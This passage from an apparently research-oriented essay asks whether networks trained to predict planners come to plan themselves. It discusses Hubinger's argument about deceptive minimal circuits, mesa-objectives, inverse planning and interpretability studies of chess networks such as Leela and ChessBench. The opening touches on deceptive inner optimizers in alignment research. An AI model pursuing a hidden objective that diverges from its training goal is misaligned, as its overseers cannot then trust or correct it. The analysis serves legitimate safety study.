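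Three months later, their lead author argued nearly the opposite in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019). He considers a large set of problems such as "classify this image according to this training data". The fastest way to solve all of them may be to run a learning algorithm, as people do. The smallest circuit would then contain a search over models, and the model it finds need not be small or safe, because the fastest search doesn't generally find the fastest model. One commenter objected that a circuit could skip the learning and contain the right answers, or good heuristics for each problem. Hubinger replied that a table of answers grows with the number of problems, while a learning algorithm doesn't. He thought something like gradient descent would be hard to beat for finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The commenter conceded the point about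 tables but still expected heuristics to beat a learning algorithm. Neither had a proof, and the formal part of Hubinger's argument assumes that the smallest circuit performs a search.

### What gradient descent selects

Developers fix the number of weights and the amount of computation per token before training starts, and gradient descent then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Needing only a tenth of the weights doesn't lower a program's loss, so gradient descent isn't a search for the shortest program or the smallest circuit.

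*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues that training doesn't favour search merely because a search program is short. Human programmers like short programs because they are easy to write and check, and a short exact solution is often a search. A network limited to, for example, 50 steps in sequence gains nothing from being easy to write. Any computation it uses to consider candidates is unavailable for improving a direct answer, so a large bundle of heuristics may do better. The post makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, where no shortcut competes with search. Its claim covers only search, so a network might still represent a desired outcome and steer towards it as a thermostat does.

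Defenders of step 3 have several replies. One commenter expected networks to learn many heuristics together with a search that uses them, much like the quadratic version of the toy model. The post's author agreed that networks might already do this, but didn't want to call a few steps of improvement on a good first guess "search". John Wentworth, a researcher who expects trained systems to contain search, defined search as any general method that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a solution, and rejected the idea that it means listing candidates. People facing hard problems spend most of their time on subproblems and analogies, and consider few complete solutions. A general method like this could be both compact and feasible to run. This is probably the best reply, but it widens the meaning of "planner", and evidence for a planner in this wider sense isn't evidence that a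 network compares courses of action.

In another reply, a commenter tried to recover the preference for short programs indirectly. Simple behaviours may correspond to more settings of the weights than complicated ones, in which case training from a random start would tend to find them. The author answered that gradient descent favours functions that are small in a certain mathematical sense, and these need not have short descriptions. His example was a model consisting of a single N by N grid of numbers. Simpler grids exist, but almost every random grid has no description shorter than its N² entries. The commenter accepted that the indirect argument needs extra assumptions about which behaviours count as the same.

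The philosopher Joe Carlsmith complains that discussions of this topic are often vague about what simplicity means and how gradient descent is supposed to select for it. There is a fair amount of evidence that trained networks tend to learn functions that are simple in some sense, but it supports step 3 only if planners are simpler than the alternatives in that sense.

### From planner to goal

Even if training did find a compact program that plans, it might be unclear what goal to ascribe to it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the corresponding problem for people. They describe a person by a policy π, which gives her action in every situation. They then try to split π into a reward function R, which scores actions, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. A planner in this sense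 can include any bias, and can even be a rule that ignores the reward. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π.

Suppose a woman walks to the kitchen by the shortest route. At least four pairs fit:

- She likes being in the kitchen and picks the quickest way there.
- She likes nothing, and her planner produces this walk whatever the reward is.
- She likes each step that she in fact takes, and looks only one step ahead.
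- She hates being in the kitchen, and always picks the route that is worst by her own lights.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the sensible pair is not simpler than the others by enough to matter. Applying p to R gives π, so adding a few bits to a description of any fitting pair gives a description of π. A few more bits turn π into the second or third pair. Both pairs are therefore within a constant of the shortest description possible. The fourth pair needs only two more minus signs than the first. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that, for real people, the sensible pair is considerably longer than the others, because it must specify biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

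The size of the constant depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by considering only languages in which the conversions above are short. They propose adding "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want.

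Even with this result, a compact predictor of the woman may well run a route planner, because the shortest way to write down "she likes each step that she takes" may be to run one and give its choice a score of 1. Simplicity alone doesn't settle whether she loves the kitchen or hates it, but choosing either description makes no difference to log loss. The follow-up post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that such pairs make identical predictions, so no data can favour one over another.

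There are two good replies in defence of the ordinary notion of a goal. The first is that Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the whole policy, which leaves nothing to predict. A real predictor sees a few walks and has to extend them. If the woman has only ever walked from the bedroom, the first pair can still be used to predict her walk from the garden, but a list of the steps she has liked so far can't. This rules out lists, but not the pair with two minus signs.

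The other reply is that researchers can, in principle, look inside a trained network. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's mesa-objective, the criterion its search actually uses, from its behavioural objective, the one a perfect observer would infer from its actions. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective in this sense. Inspection could show that a network computes distances to the kitchen and picks the smallest, which would exclude the second and third pairs. It would not exclude the fourth, but picking the highest R and picking the lowest −R are practically the same computation, so the remaining ambiguity may be only a matter of labels.

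### Whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure

A more general conjecture, that systems that behave like agents are probably built like agents, would make much of the argument about description length unnecessary if true. Scott Garrabrant raised the question in a short post in 2019. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), John Wentworth gave a version that drew more attention. He asked whether a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a model of the world and a search process. An overview page, *Agent structure problem*, calls this a "pre-formal conjecture". A research project described in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* ended without finding a theorem to prove.

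The discussion under Wentworth's post shows why the conjecture is hard to state precisely. Alex Flint suggested a virus that makes a whole population cough, and a computer that waits 24 hours and then uses an unknown software flaw to take over machines across the internet. Both have large, specific effects far away without planning. Adam Jermyn replied that the computer succeeds only until somebody fixes the flaw, whereas an agent would look for another one. Wentworth said he had meant to require this kind of robustness from the start. That condition makes the conjecture more plausible but limits it to systems that can cope with a wide range of obstacles, which most text prediction doesn't obviously require.

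Flint also described an agent with no separate model of the world. It repeatedly draws many candidate models, scores each by its fit with the evidence, and adjusts its plan slightly in the direction each model favours, in proportion to that model's score. In the long run it should reach the same plan as an agent that first settles on its beliefs and then plans, though generally with more computation. Nothing in its memory corresponds to what it believes overall. It still improves a plan step by step, so it shows that an agent can plan without keeping its beliefs separate from its planning. Flint thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient agents do keep them separate.

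If a network predicts a planner exactly, and a program samples moves from it and carries them out, the resulting behaviour will match the planner's, even when something unexpected blocks the route. A proof of the conjecture would therefore imply that the network probably contains a world model and a search, at least while it continues that planner's text. It would not imply that the search keeps the same goal in the next document. Real networks predict planners only approximately, so the theorem would apply to them only if their sampled behaviour were still robust enough to count as an agent's.

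## Predicting a competent agent from its goal alone

A predictor may be able to forecast what an agent will achieve without working out its plan, by assuming that the plan will succeed. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky asks what a weak chess player can predict about Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. Suppose Kasparov plays Mr. G, a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky can't tell from single moves which player is stronger, so in any position he would guess the same move for both, the one that looks best to him. But he expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city can't say which way her friend will turn at the next junction, but she can predict that they will reach the airport. She needs to know that her friend wants her to catch the flight, drives well enough and knows the city, but she doesn't need to know where the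 drive starts.

In the comments on *Belief in intelligence*, one reader objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable hole, though gravity isn't intelligent. Another replied that the probabilities of each bounce are enough to predict where the pinball ends up. Exact probabilities for both players' moves in every position of Kasparov's game would likewise determine the chance of each result, since one could draw moves from them and play out thousands of games. An observer relies on Kasparov's goal because she doesn't have those probabilities, so the second reader was not quite right to add that predicting his win requires knowing that he is trying to win.

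A third commenter compared Kasparov to a thermostat set to 20°C. The temperature of the room is easy to predict, but when the heating comes on depends on the weather and the number of guests. So predicting a result from the goal alone works for anything that reliably corrects its course towards that result, whether or not it plans.

Log loss, however, measures how well a predictor predicts the moves. If an ideal predictor learns a fact in advance, its total loss falls on average by at most the entropy of that fact, which is the average number of bits needed to convey it. A chess game has three possible results, so knowing the result lowers the total loss by at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, on average. In a game of 80 moves, that is about 0.02 bits per move.

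### Stances towards chess computers and circles

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three stances that a player can take towards a chess computer she is trying to beat. From the physical stance, she traces the currents through its circuits. From the design stance, she follows its program and assumes that it runs correctly. If both are too complicated, she can take the intentional stance. She then treats the computer as a rational agent with information and goals, and predicts that it will make the most rational move given both.

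The intentional stance lets a chess player ignore the computer's circuits and program, but she still has to plan, because she must find the most rational move herself. Dennett notes that this can fail when the goals and information don't single out one best move, or when the player is worse at chess than the computer. He later wrote in *True Believers* (1981) that reasoning from an agent's beliefs and desires yields a decision in many cases but not all.

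The planning is sometimes trivial. In one of Dennett's examples, a mouse sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, and anyone can predict which way it will go. An outcome can be easy to predict even when the steps leading to it are hard to predict. A passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* contrasts a Martian who charts the many physical paths events could take with an Earthling who predicts where they will lead. Dennett's explanation is that patterns of belief and desire hold despite a great deal of physical variation.

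Infants seem to use a simpler version of this method. In an experiment in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), infants repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then took the rectangle away. The infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight across, although they had seen the jump before. Researchers take longer looking as a sign of surprise. Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, call this the teleological stance, in which one-year-olds relate an action to a goal and to the obstacles in the way, and expect the action to be efficient. Infants can do this without attributing beliefs or desires to the circle, but they need some idea of which route is efficient. That is easy in an empty space, where the best route is a straight line.

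Prediction is harder in a kitchen. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, point out that someone who wants coffee could make it in countless ways, including planting a coffee bush in the garden. The goal alone doesn't rule any of them out, so an observer needs further assumptions. One assumption that takes little computation is that people will do what they usually do. An observer who associates filling the machine with the tap will usually be right, without planning anything. But if the water is off, that association will still lead her to predict the tap. To predict that the person will reach for a bottle of mineral water, she has to work out what would achieve the goal without tap water.

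### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turn this kind of reasoning into a calculation with two steps. The first uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the actions so far:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) · P(goal)

The second predicts the next action under each possible goal, and weights each prediction by the probability of that goal:

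P(next action | actions) = Σ P(next action | goal) · P(goal | actions)

with the sum running over all the goals.

Suppose a woman is walking along a very long corridor with a café at the left end and a library at the right. Both goals are equally likely, and each of her steps has a 90 percent chance of being towards the true one. She takes two steps to the left. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if she wants the café and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if she wants the library. The probability that she wants the café is therefore 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988. The chance that her third step is also to the left is

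0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1 ≈ 0.89

An observer who knew that she wanted the café would put the probability at 0.90, so her first two steps have revealed almost everything about her goal that helps predict the third.

Over 100 steps, a predictor that always gives even odds loses 100 bits. One that knows her goal from the start loses about 47 on average, and one that has to infer it loses at most one bit more, because the choice between two equally likely goals has an entropy of one bit. A predictor that can use goals therefore gets nearly all of this improvement even if it isn't told which goal she has. This puts strong pressure on networks during training to infer goals from text, and there is some evidence that language models do.

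The corridor makes one part of the calculation look easier than it is. "Towards the café" is just a direction there, but in a maze the observer has to know which step shortens the route around the walls. Baker and colleagues compute this by planning. They describe the maze as a Markov decision problem, which lists the possible positions, the moves available in each, where the moves lead and what they cost. An algorithm then finds the expected cost of reaching the goal after each possible move. The model assumes that the agent picks moves with probabilities

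P(move | goal) ∝ exp(β · value of the move)

where the value is minus the expected cost. A high β describes an agent that nearly always takes the best move, and a β of zero one that moves at random. In the corridor, a step in the wrong direction makes the walk two steps longer. If each step costs 1, a β of about 1.1 gives the 90 percent in the example.

Baker and colleagues note that inverse planning is considerably harder than ordinary planning because it also has to search through the possible goals. Their model still needs a planner to infer the goal, and it runs one for each goal it considers, so three possible goals require three runs. Stored results would be out of date as soon as someone moved a wall. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), an earlier paper by the same researchers, applied the method to such changes.

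Their 2009 experiments suggest that people's expectations follow a similar pattern. In one, 23 people watched an animated "alien" move to a goal from up to four starting points, then rated which of two routes it would take from a new one. In some conditions, the alien had always made a detour through the same square. A model that allowed for an intermediate goal had a correlation of 0.96 with people's ratings. A model with a single fixed goal always predicted the direct route, and its correlation was about zero.

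Baker and colleagues also tested a cruder rule, that the agent's goal is probably whatever it last moved towards. When another 16 people judged what an agent's goal had been at an earlier point on its path, the rule's correlation with their judgments was 0.91, against 0.95 for the best planning model. When the task was to predict a route from a new starting point, the correlation for an extended version of the rule was only 0.54. Simple cues may therefore be nearly enough to recognize a goal, but not to predict how the agent will act in a new situation. The researchers drew the routes themselves, so the correlations measure agreement with people's expectations, not success at predicting a real agent. People could also arrive at the same ratings without planning as the model does.

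### Prediction given success

An observer can also start from the assumption that the agent will succeed. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(move | success) = P(move) · P(success | move) / P(success)

where every term also depends on the present situation. The first factor on the right is the ordinary probability of the move, and the second is the chance of reaching the goal after it. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

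Suppose a club player has three plausible moves, and the predictor knows that she went on to win:

| Move | Ordinary probability | Chance of winning after it | Probability given that she won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the pawn | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Retreat the knight | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Castle | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Given that she wins, her most likely move is to retreat the knight, because taking the pawn, though more natural, falls into a trap. The predictor can work this out only from the chances of winning in the third column. Estimating those chances is what a planner does when it rates each option by how well it serves the goal.

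This doesn't show that the predictor has to search. It might estimate the chances of winning from a position using similar positions in earlier games, and researchers have trained networks to predict a chess engine's moves without any search. The ordinary probabilities can also already reflect the player's planning. A grandmaster rarely falls into simple traps, so if the probabilities for her moves are accurate, knowing that she won changes them less than it would for a weaker player.

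The calculation is useful even when the agent has no plan. Imagine a drunk man on the middle square of a row of five, with his home at one end and a ditch at the other. He tosses a coin to choose the direction of each step and stops when he reaches either end. His chance of getting home is 3/4 from the square next to home, 1/2 from the middle and 1/4 from the square next to the ditch. Someone who knows that he got home should put the probability that his first step was toward home at 0.5 × 0.75 / 0.5, or 75 percent. Knowing the ending makes him seem to be heading home on purpose. Predicting his steps requires the same success chances that a planner would use, even though he isn't planning. Someone predicting the rest of a news report that opens with the outcome is in the same position.

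With five squares, the chances of success are easy to compute. Pachet and Roy (2026) show in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that computing them can become infeasible when each token may depend on all the text before it. They use a logical formula, such as "A or B", with m variables. A simple language model writes m random bits, each setting one variable to true or false. The text ends there if these values make the formula true, and otherwise the model writes one more symbol before ending. Every next-token probability is easy to compute, because the hardest step is checking whether the given bits make the formula true.

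Suppose we want only the texts that end right after the m bits. Their total probability is the fraction of the 2^m settings that make the formula true. For "A or B" this is 3/4. The text always ends in time if A is true, and half of the time if A is false, so the formula for prediction given success puts the probability that A is true at 0.5 × 1 / 0.75, or 2/3. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 settings. Pachet and Roy prove that computing the total exactly is #P-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Finding the single most probable text is also hard in general (NP-hard).

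The result is about steering a fixed model, for instance towards a line of exactly twelve syllables, but it also applies to prediction. Suppose a text states the formula, announces that the bits that follow will make it true, and then gives the bits. For any setting of the bits that makes the formula true, the product of an exact predictor's probabilities for those bits is one divided by the number of such settings. If the formula is "A or B" and both are true, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/2, and their product is 1/3. An exact predictor could therefore be used to count the settings that make the formula true, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

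The theorem covers exact answers in the worst case. Pachet and Roy also identify easy cases, such as models that summarize the past in a limited number of states, where one can tabulate the success chances as for the drunk man. The proof rules out a general shortcut from "this will succeed" to the right next token, but it doesn't show how hard it is to estimate the chances in ordinary writing well enough to lower the loss.

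### What a goal settles in a text

When a predictor knows only a competent agent's goal, the final outcome is the easiest thing to predict, as with Kasparov's win or the arrival at the airport. Broad features of the plan are often predictable too, since most people who make coffee heat water at some point, and a grandmaster is unlikely to give up her queen for nothing. The exact next move or word is usually the hardest to predict, and this is what language models are trained to predict.

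Consider a letter from a resident who wants the town council to drop its plan to close the library on Sundays:

> Closing on Sundays would save £9,000 a year. But 212 people came on an average Sunday in March, and most were pupils with nowhere quiet to work. The council should reject the plan.

A reader who knows the writer's conclusion can be almost certain of the word "reject". If she had otherwise given even odds to "reject" and "adopt", knowing the conclusion would reduce her surprise at the word by nearly one bit. She can also predict that the writer will very likely turn back to his own side after the first sentence, because he has just conceded a point to the other side. She can't tell from the conclusion whether he will start with "But", "However" or "Still".

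By contrast, the number 212 carries about 10 bits of information for a reader who considers every number from 1 to 999 equally likely. The writer's aim suggests a large number, but ruling out everything below 100 reduces this by only 0.15 bits, because 900 of the 999 numbers are still possible. The aim narrows down the word "pupils" more, since the writer needs visitors who will get the council's sympathy, but pensioners or young parents would have done just as well. Other words, such as "on" before "Sundays", depend mostly on grammar, and a writer on the other side would have used them too.

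Planning could help a reader most in predicting the opening sentence. A skilled writer who concedes a point will choose one she can answer. To predict her choice, a reader could list the objections to Sunday opening, think of a reply to each, and see which are easiest to overcome. This planning on the writer's behalf might show that the money is a better point to concede than, for example, the staff's need for a day off. But a reader who has seen many letters to councils may expect the cost to come first anyway. Planning would improve the reader's prediction only where this letter departs from the usual pattern for a reason the reader could work out.

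### Authors who make mistakes

Real agents make mistakes, so a predictor that combines a goal with an assumption of competence will be wrong about them. It would predict that the club player in the table sees the trap and leaves the pawn, but she takes it 70 percent of the time. Dennett advises starting from perfect rationality and revising downward when an agent shows flaws. He admits that irrational agents raise "particularly knotty problems of interpretation", which he doesn't try to solve in *True Believers*.

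Baker and colleagues describe a woman who is walking down a street when she suddenly turns and runs back. An observer could explain this in several ways. She may be acting erratically, which their model represents by a low β. She may have changed her mind about where to go. Or she may have been on an errand, such as posting a letter, and finished it. These explanations lead to different predictions. If she is erratic, she could turn round again at any moment, but if she has posted her letter, she will probably keep going. An observer could explain any deviation by inventing an errand. A Bayesian observer guards against this by giving complicated goals a lower prior probability, so an errand becomes credible only after a long detour, or after the same detour several times.

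Treating mistakes as noise takes little computation, but it can be quite inaccurate. The formula with β gives equal probabilities to moves of equal value. Suppose that in some position 20 moves are equally bad because they all lose the queen, and that 40 percent of beginners choose the same one because it captures a pawn. The formula can't give that move more than 5 percent for any β, so the log loss when a beginner plays it is at least 4.3 bits. It would be 1.3 bits for a predictor that gave the move 40 percent. A low β also spreads probability over many moves that hardly any beginner would consider.

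The alternative is to model the bias itself. A planner that counts captured pieces but ignores the opponent's reply would take the pawn, much as a beginner does. This builds the beginner's flaw into the planner, similar to what Kulveit suggested for systematic mistakes. In this position, a predictor could do about as well without planning by storing the fact that beginners like to capture pawns. The flawed planner does better when the same bias produces a mistake the predictor has never seen, for example with an unusual arrangement of pieces.

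So the objection refutes the assumption of perfect competence, but it doesn't show that predictors can do without planning. It also makes the shortcut less useful, because the predictor has to know how an author tends to go wrong as well as what she wants. Baker and colleagues suggest that their simple model may do well because people move through space almost optimally, and they acknowledge that human action is often less rational. There is little reason to expect people to write letters to the council as efficiently as they walk around walls.

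## What networks learn when they are trained to imitate search

Networks trained to predict a chess engine's output are a good place to check whether predicting a planner makes a network plan. Programmers know how the engine chooses its moves because they wrote its search, whereas nobody knows exactly how much planning goes into a letter to the council. Some researchers have examined these networks' activations to find out how they make their predictions.

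### Direct and amortized optimization

Someone packing a car for a holiday can try one arrangement after another until all the suitcases fit. After twenty holidays, she may be able to look at the pile and put each case in the right place straight away. Trying arrangements is direct optimization, which searches afresh for every case. Packing from experience is amortized optimization, which uses what earlier searches taught to give an answer at once. (The term comes from accounting, where a firm spreads the cost of a machine over the years it is in use.)

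In chess, let Q(s, a) be the chance of winning from position s after move a. A direct optimizer estimates Q in each new position by searching through what might follow, and outputs

best(s) = the move a with the highest Q(s, a)

To avoid running a long search for every new position, developers run the search on a great many positions in advance and train a network to predict the results. The network can then predict the result for a new position with very little computation, however long the search would have taken.

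This describes where the training data came from, but not how the network works inside. The network may rely on stored patterns, for example that a knight attacking the king and queen at once usually wins material. Or gradient descent may have found a computation that works through future moves in a single pass.

### ChessBench

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games played by people on the chess website Lichess. They had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds of search per move. The resulting data set, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion estimates, which would take about 24 years to compute one at a time.

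They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters. Given a position and a candidate move, it assigns probabilities to 128 ranges of winning chances. To play, a program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected value. The complete system therefore compares options, but it does so outside the network and looks only one move ahead. Any deeper planning would have to happen inside the network.

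Memorizing positions can't explain the results, since almost every game soon reaches a position nobody has played before. The network also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 test puzzles, getting every move right, though only 1.33 percent of the puzzles had starting positions in the training data.

In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. In a tournament among programs, it was rated 2299, and Stockfish, using the same search that had produced the training data, was rated 2711. The tournament also included Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a tree search.

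| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench network, 270 million parameters | None beyond comparing legal moves | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, its teacher | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela's policy network alone | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with search | 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |

The ratings of 2895 and 2299 come from different groups of opponents who rarely play each other, so they may not be comparable. People also tend to resign lost games, whereas programs play on, and the network is bad at finishing games it is winning. Its only input is the current board, and it gives nearly the same value to every winning move, so it can switch between a mate in three and a mate in five without delivering either. The researchers reduced this problem by having Stockfish choose among the network's top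 five moves when all of them were almost certain to win. A chess master who looked at some of the games also found occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more than people do. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for networks of this kind, because nearly all the evidence from games against people comes from online blitz.

The tournament says more about how much of the search the network absorbed, because the network and its teacher played in the same pool. By the usual Elo formula, a player rated 412 points below an opponent has an expected score of

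1 / (1 + 10^(412/400)) ≈ 0.085

or between 8 and 9 points in 100 games. The network's approximation of Stockfish is therefore good enough to beat strong human players at blitz, but would lose badly to Stockfish itself. More parameters helped less and less. Going from 9 million to 136 million raised the tournament rating by 234 points, and roughly doubling that raised it by another 40. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether further scaling would close the gap.

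### Unfamiliar positions

A search procedure works from any starting position as long as the rules stay the same, but stored patterns from familiar positions may not work in unfamiliar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested this with a network that also had about 270 million parameters. They trained it on the best moves in ChessBench, leaving out positions that can arise only through pawn promotion. In most of the unfamiliar settings they tried, at least 95 percent of its moves were legal.

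Its choice of moves adapted less well. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third out of six at standard chess. It came fifth at Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rows but keeps the goal of the game. Against players on Lichess, however, its ratings for the two games were almost the same (1550 and 1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also depend on memorized openings, so shuffling the pieces handicaps both sides, while Stockfish searches the same way whatever the starting position.

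This suggests that part of the network's strength at standard chess comes from patterns tied to familiar positions. The network could still be looking ahead, because look-ahead also helps less when the network misjudges the unfamiliar positions it reaches. A third game, Horde, gives White 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing all of them. The network came last, but its training data contained no games with that goal, so the result may reflect a failure to recognize the goal as much as a failure to plan.

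### Look-ahead in Leela's policy network

Leela's search runs many simulations. Each one starts at the current position and follows moves that the policy network rates highly or that have done well so far, until it reaches a new position. Another output of the network estimates the chance of winning from there, and Leela credits this estimate to the moves that led to it. Better moves therefore get more visits, and Leela plays the most visited move.

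The visit counts also serve as the policy network's training target. If 280 of 400 simulations begin with a knight move, 80 with a pawn move and 40 with castling, the target is 70, 20 and 10 percent. Training scores the network's probabilities against these shares by log loss, so the policy network is a predictor in the ordinary sense, and a tree search generates the data it predicts.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for traces of future moves inside a network trained to imitate search. The network comes from the chess engine Leela, which improves through reinforcement learning by playing against itself, but its developers trained this network by supervised learning on searches that an earlier network had guided. It has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, much as a language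 model does for each token.

The researchers chose puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't, which left about 22,500 out of 900,000. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook doesn't move there until two turns later.

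To test this, Jenner and colleagues changed a small detail of the board, such as a single piece, so that the network preferred another move. They then ran the network on the original board, but replaced the activations on one square with those from the altered board. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations on the third move's target square reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding the squares directly involved in the first move or the alteration, the most influential other square had an average effect of only 0.55.

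The researchers also found an attention head (a component that copies information between squares) that often carries information from the target square of the third move back to that of the first. Blocking this one connection reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads link squares according to how a particular piece moves, such as squares a knight's move apart. When the researchers stopped these heads from passing on the consequences of the third move, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles they tested.

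Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move from the network's activations. Given the target of the first move, the probe was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a probe trained on a network with random weights. This result alone shows only that the activations contain information about the third move, but the interventions show that the network uses it.

This is good evidence of look-ahead, but not of planning. A network can look ahead by following one promising line to see whether it works, but planning requires comparing courses of action, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network does that. They also selected positions where look-ahead was likely, because each had one clearly winning move that a weaker network misses. The effects were strongest where the opponent's reply captures the piece that just moved, as in many sacrifices, so some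 of these components may be specialized for sacrifices.

### Solutions that later layers override

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined puzzles that the same network gets wrong. They fed the activations after each layer straight into the network's output stage to see which move it would have chosen at that point. In 8,648 selected positions, some intermediate layer ranked the right move first, but the final output was a different move. The right move in most of these positions was a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

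The right move could have ranked first in one of 15 layers by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests for look-ahead. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, and the probe identified the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles that the network solved. In the subset of puzzles where the right move still ranked first just before the last layer, they blocked the connection from the third move's target square to the first's. The right move then lost first place in 30 percent of cases. In the other 70 percent, something else must have supported the move, perhaps other look-ahead components or simpler patterns.

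They then looked for the cause of the override and found that later layers increasingly favoured moves that keep the player's own king safe and reduce the opponent's threats. When the researchers shifted the activations near the end of the network to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network played the right move in 71.7 percent of the 8,648 positions. With the same change, it also solved about a third of the puzzles in another set, which no layer had solved before. The change therefore did more than stop later layers from overriding correct moves already found, and part of its success may be due to puzzles rewarding bold play.

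Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the 8,648 positions, and on average it gave 93.1 percent of its visits to the right move, so the fault isn't in what the network was supposed to predict. They think such positions probably never occurred in training. Caution is a sensible rule for ordinary games, and a network that rarely sees an exception can lower its log loss by applying the rule everywhere. The last layers also improve the network's play overall. Its rating was 1670 when it played using only the layers up to and including the second-last, compared with 2268 for the full network.

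These positions also count against the idea that the policy network simply maximizes its estimate of winning. In 97 percent of them, the network gave a higher chance of winning to the position after the right move than to the position after the move it chose. Running it on both positions and picking the move with the higher estimate would therefore nearly always give the right answer, but a single pass does not match even this one-move comparison in these cases.

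Look-ahead also becomes less reliable as the line gets longer. Miłosz and colleagues tested a newer Leela network on forced mates, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was right. Without search, it solved 99.9 percent of mates in one, 98.8 percent of mates in two, 92.6 percent of mates in three, 77.2 percent of mates in four and 58.0 percent of mates in five. Some of this decline occurs because longer puzzles offer more chances to go wrong, but the network also appears to get the first move right less often. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If that position is about as hard as other mates in four, the chance of getting the first move right is 0.580/0.772, or about 75 percent. The same calculation gives 83 percent for mates in four and 94 percent for mates in three. An exhaustive search of the required depth would find all of these mates. The decline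 fits a network that can follow only short lines, but it also fits one with fewer stored patterns for long combinations.

Miłosz and colleagues argue that imitating a search is a poor way to train a network that will play without one. Visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for such a network, and a weaker player reaches different positions from those in the training games. They therefore trained the network further with reinforcement learning, by having it play against itself. In about 2,000 steps, this raised accuracy on a large set of puzzles from 93.9 to 94.9 percent but added at most 17 rating points. Training on puzzles alone brought accuracy to 96.8 percent but made the network 258 points weaker in whole games. Most of the evidence about look-ahead in Leela comes from puzzles, so it may be weak evidence of how the network chooses most of its moves.

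### Searches written out as text

The networks described so far learned from the results of a search. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on the search itself, using A-star, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes. In a maze, A-star keeps a list of cells it could explore next. For each cell, it adds the number of steps from the start to an estimate of the steps left to the goal, and it explores the cell with the lowest total. A cell two steps from the start and about one step from the goal has a total of 3. The researchers wrote out every cell the algorithm listed or explored, with both numbers, followed by the route it found.

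Researchers trained some networks on mazes followed by a record of the A-star algorithm's search and the route, and others on mazes followed by the route alone. The networks trained on records could reproduce A-star's output without a wrong token for over 90 percent of new mazes, although the records were thousands of tokens long. They also did better than much larger route-only networks trained on ten times as many examples.

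The difference was smaller in Sokoban, a puzzle where a worker pushes boxes onto docks. A network with 45 million parameters trained on search records found an optimal solution to 90.8 percent of the test puzzles, compared with 86.8 percent for a network of the same size trained on solutions alone. A network with 757 million parameters, also trained on solutions alone, reached 92.2 percent. So a network can learn to give the answers directly, but this seems to take more parameters or more examples.

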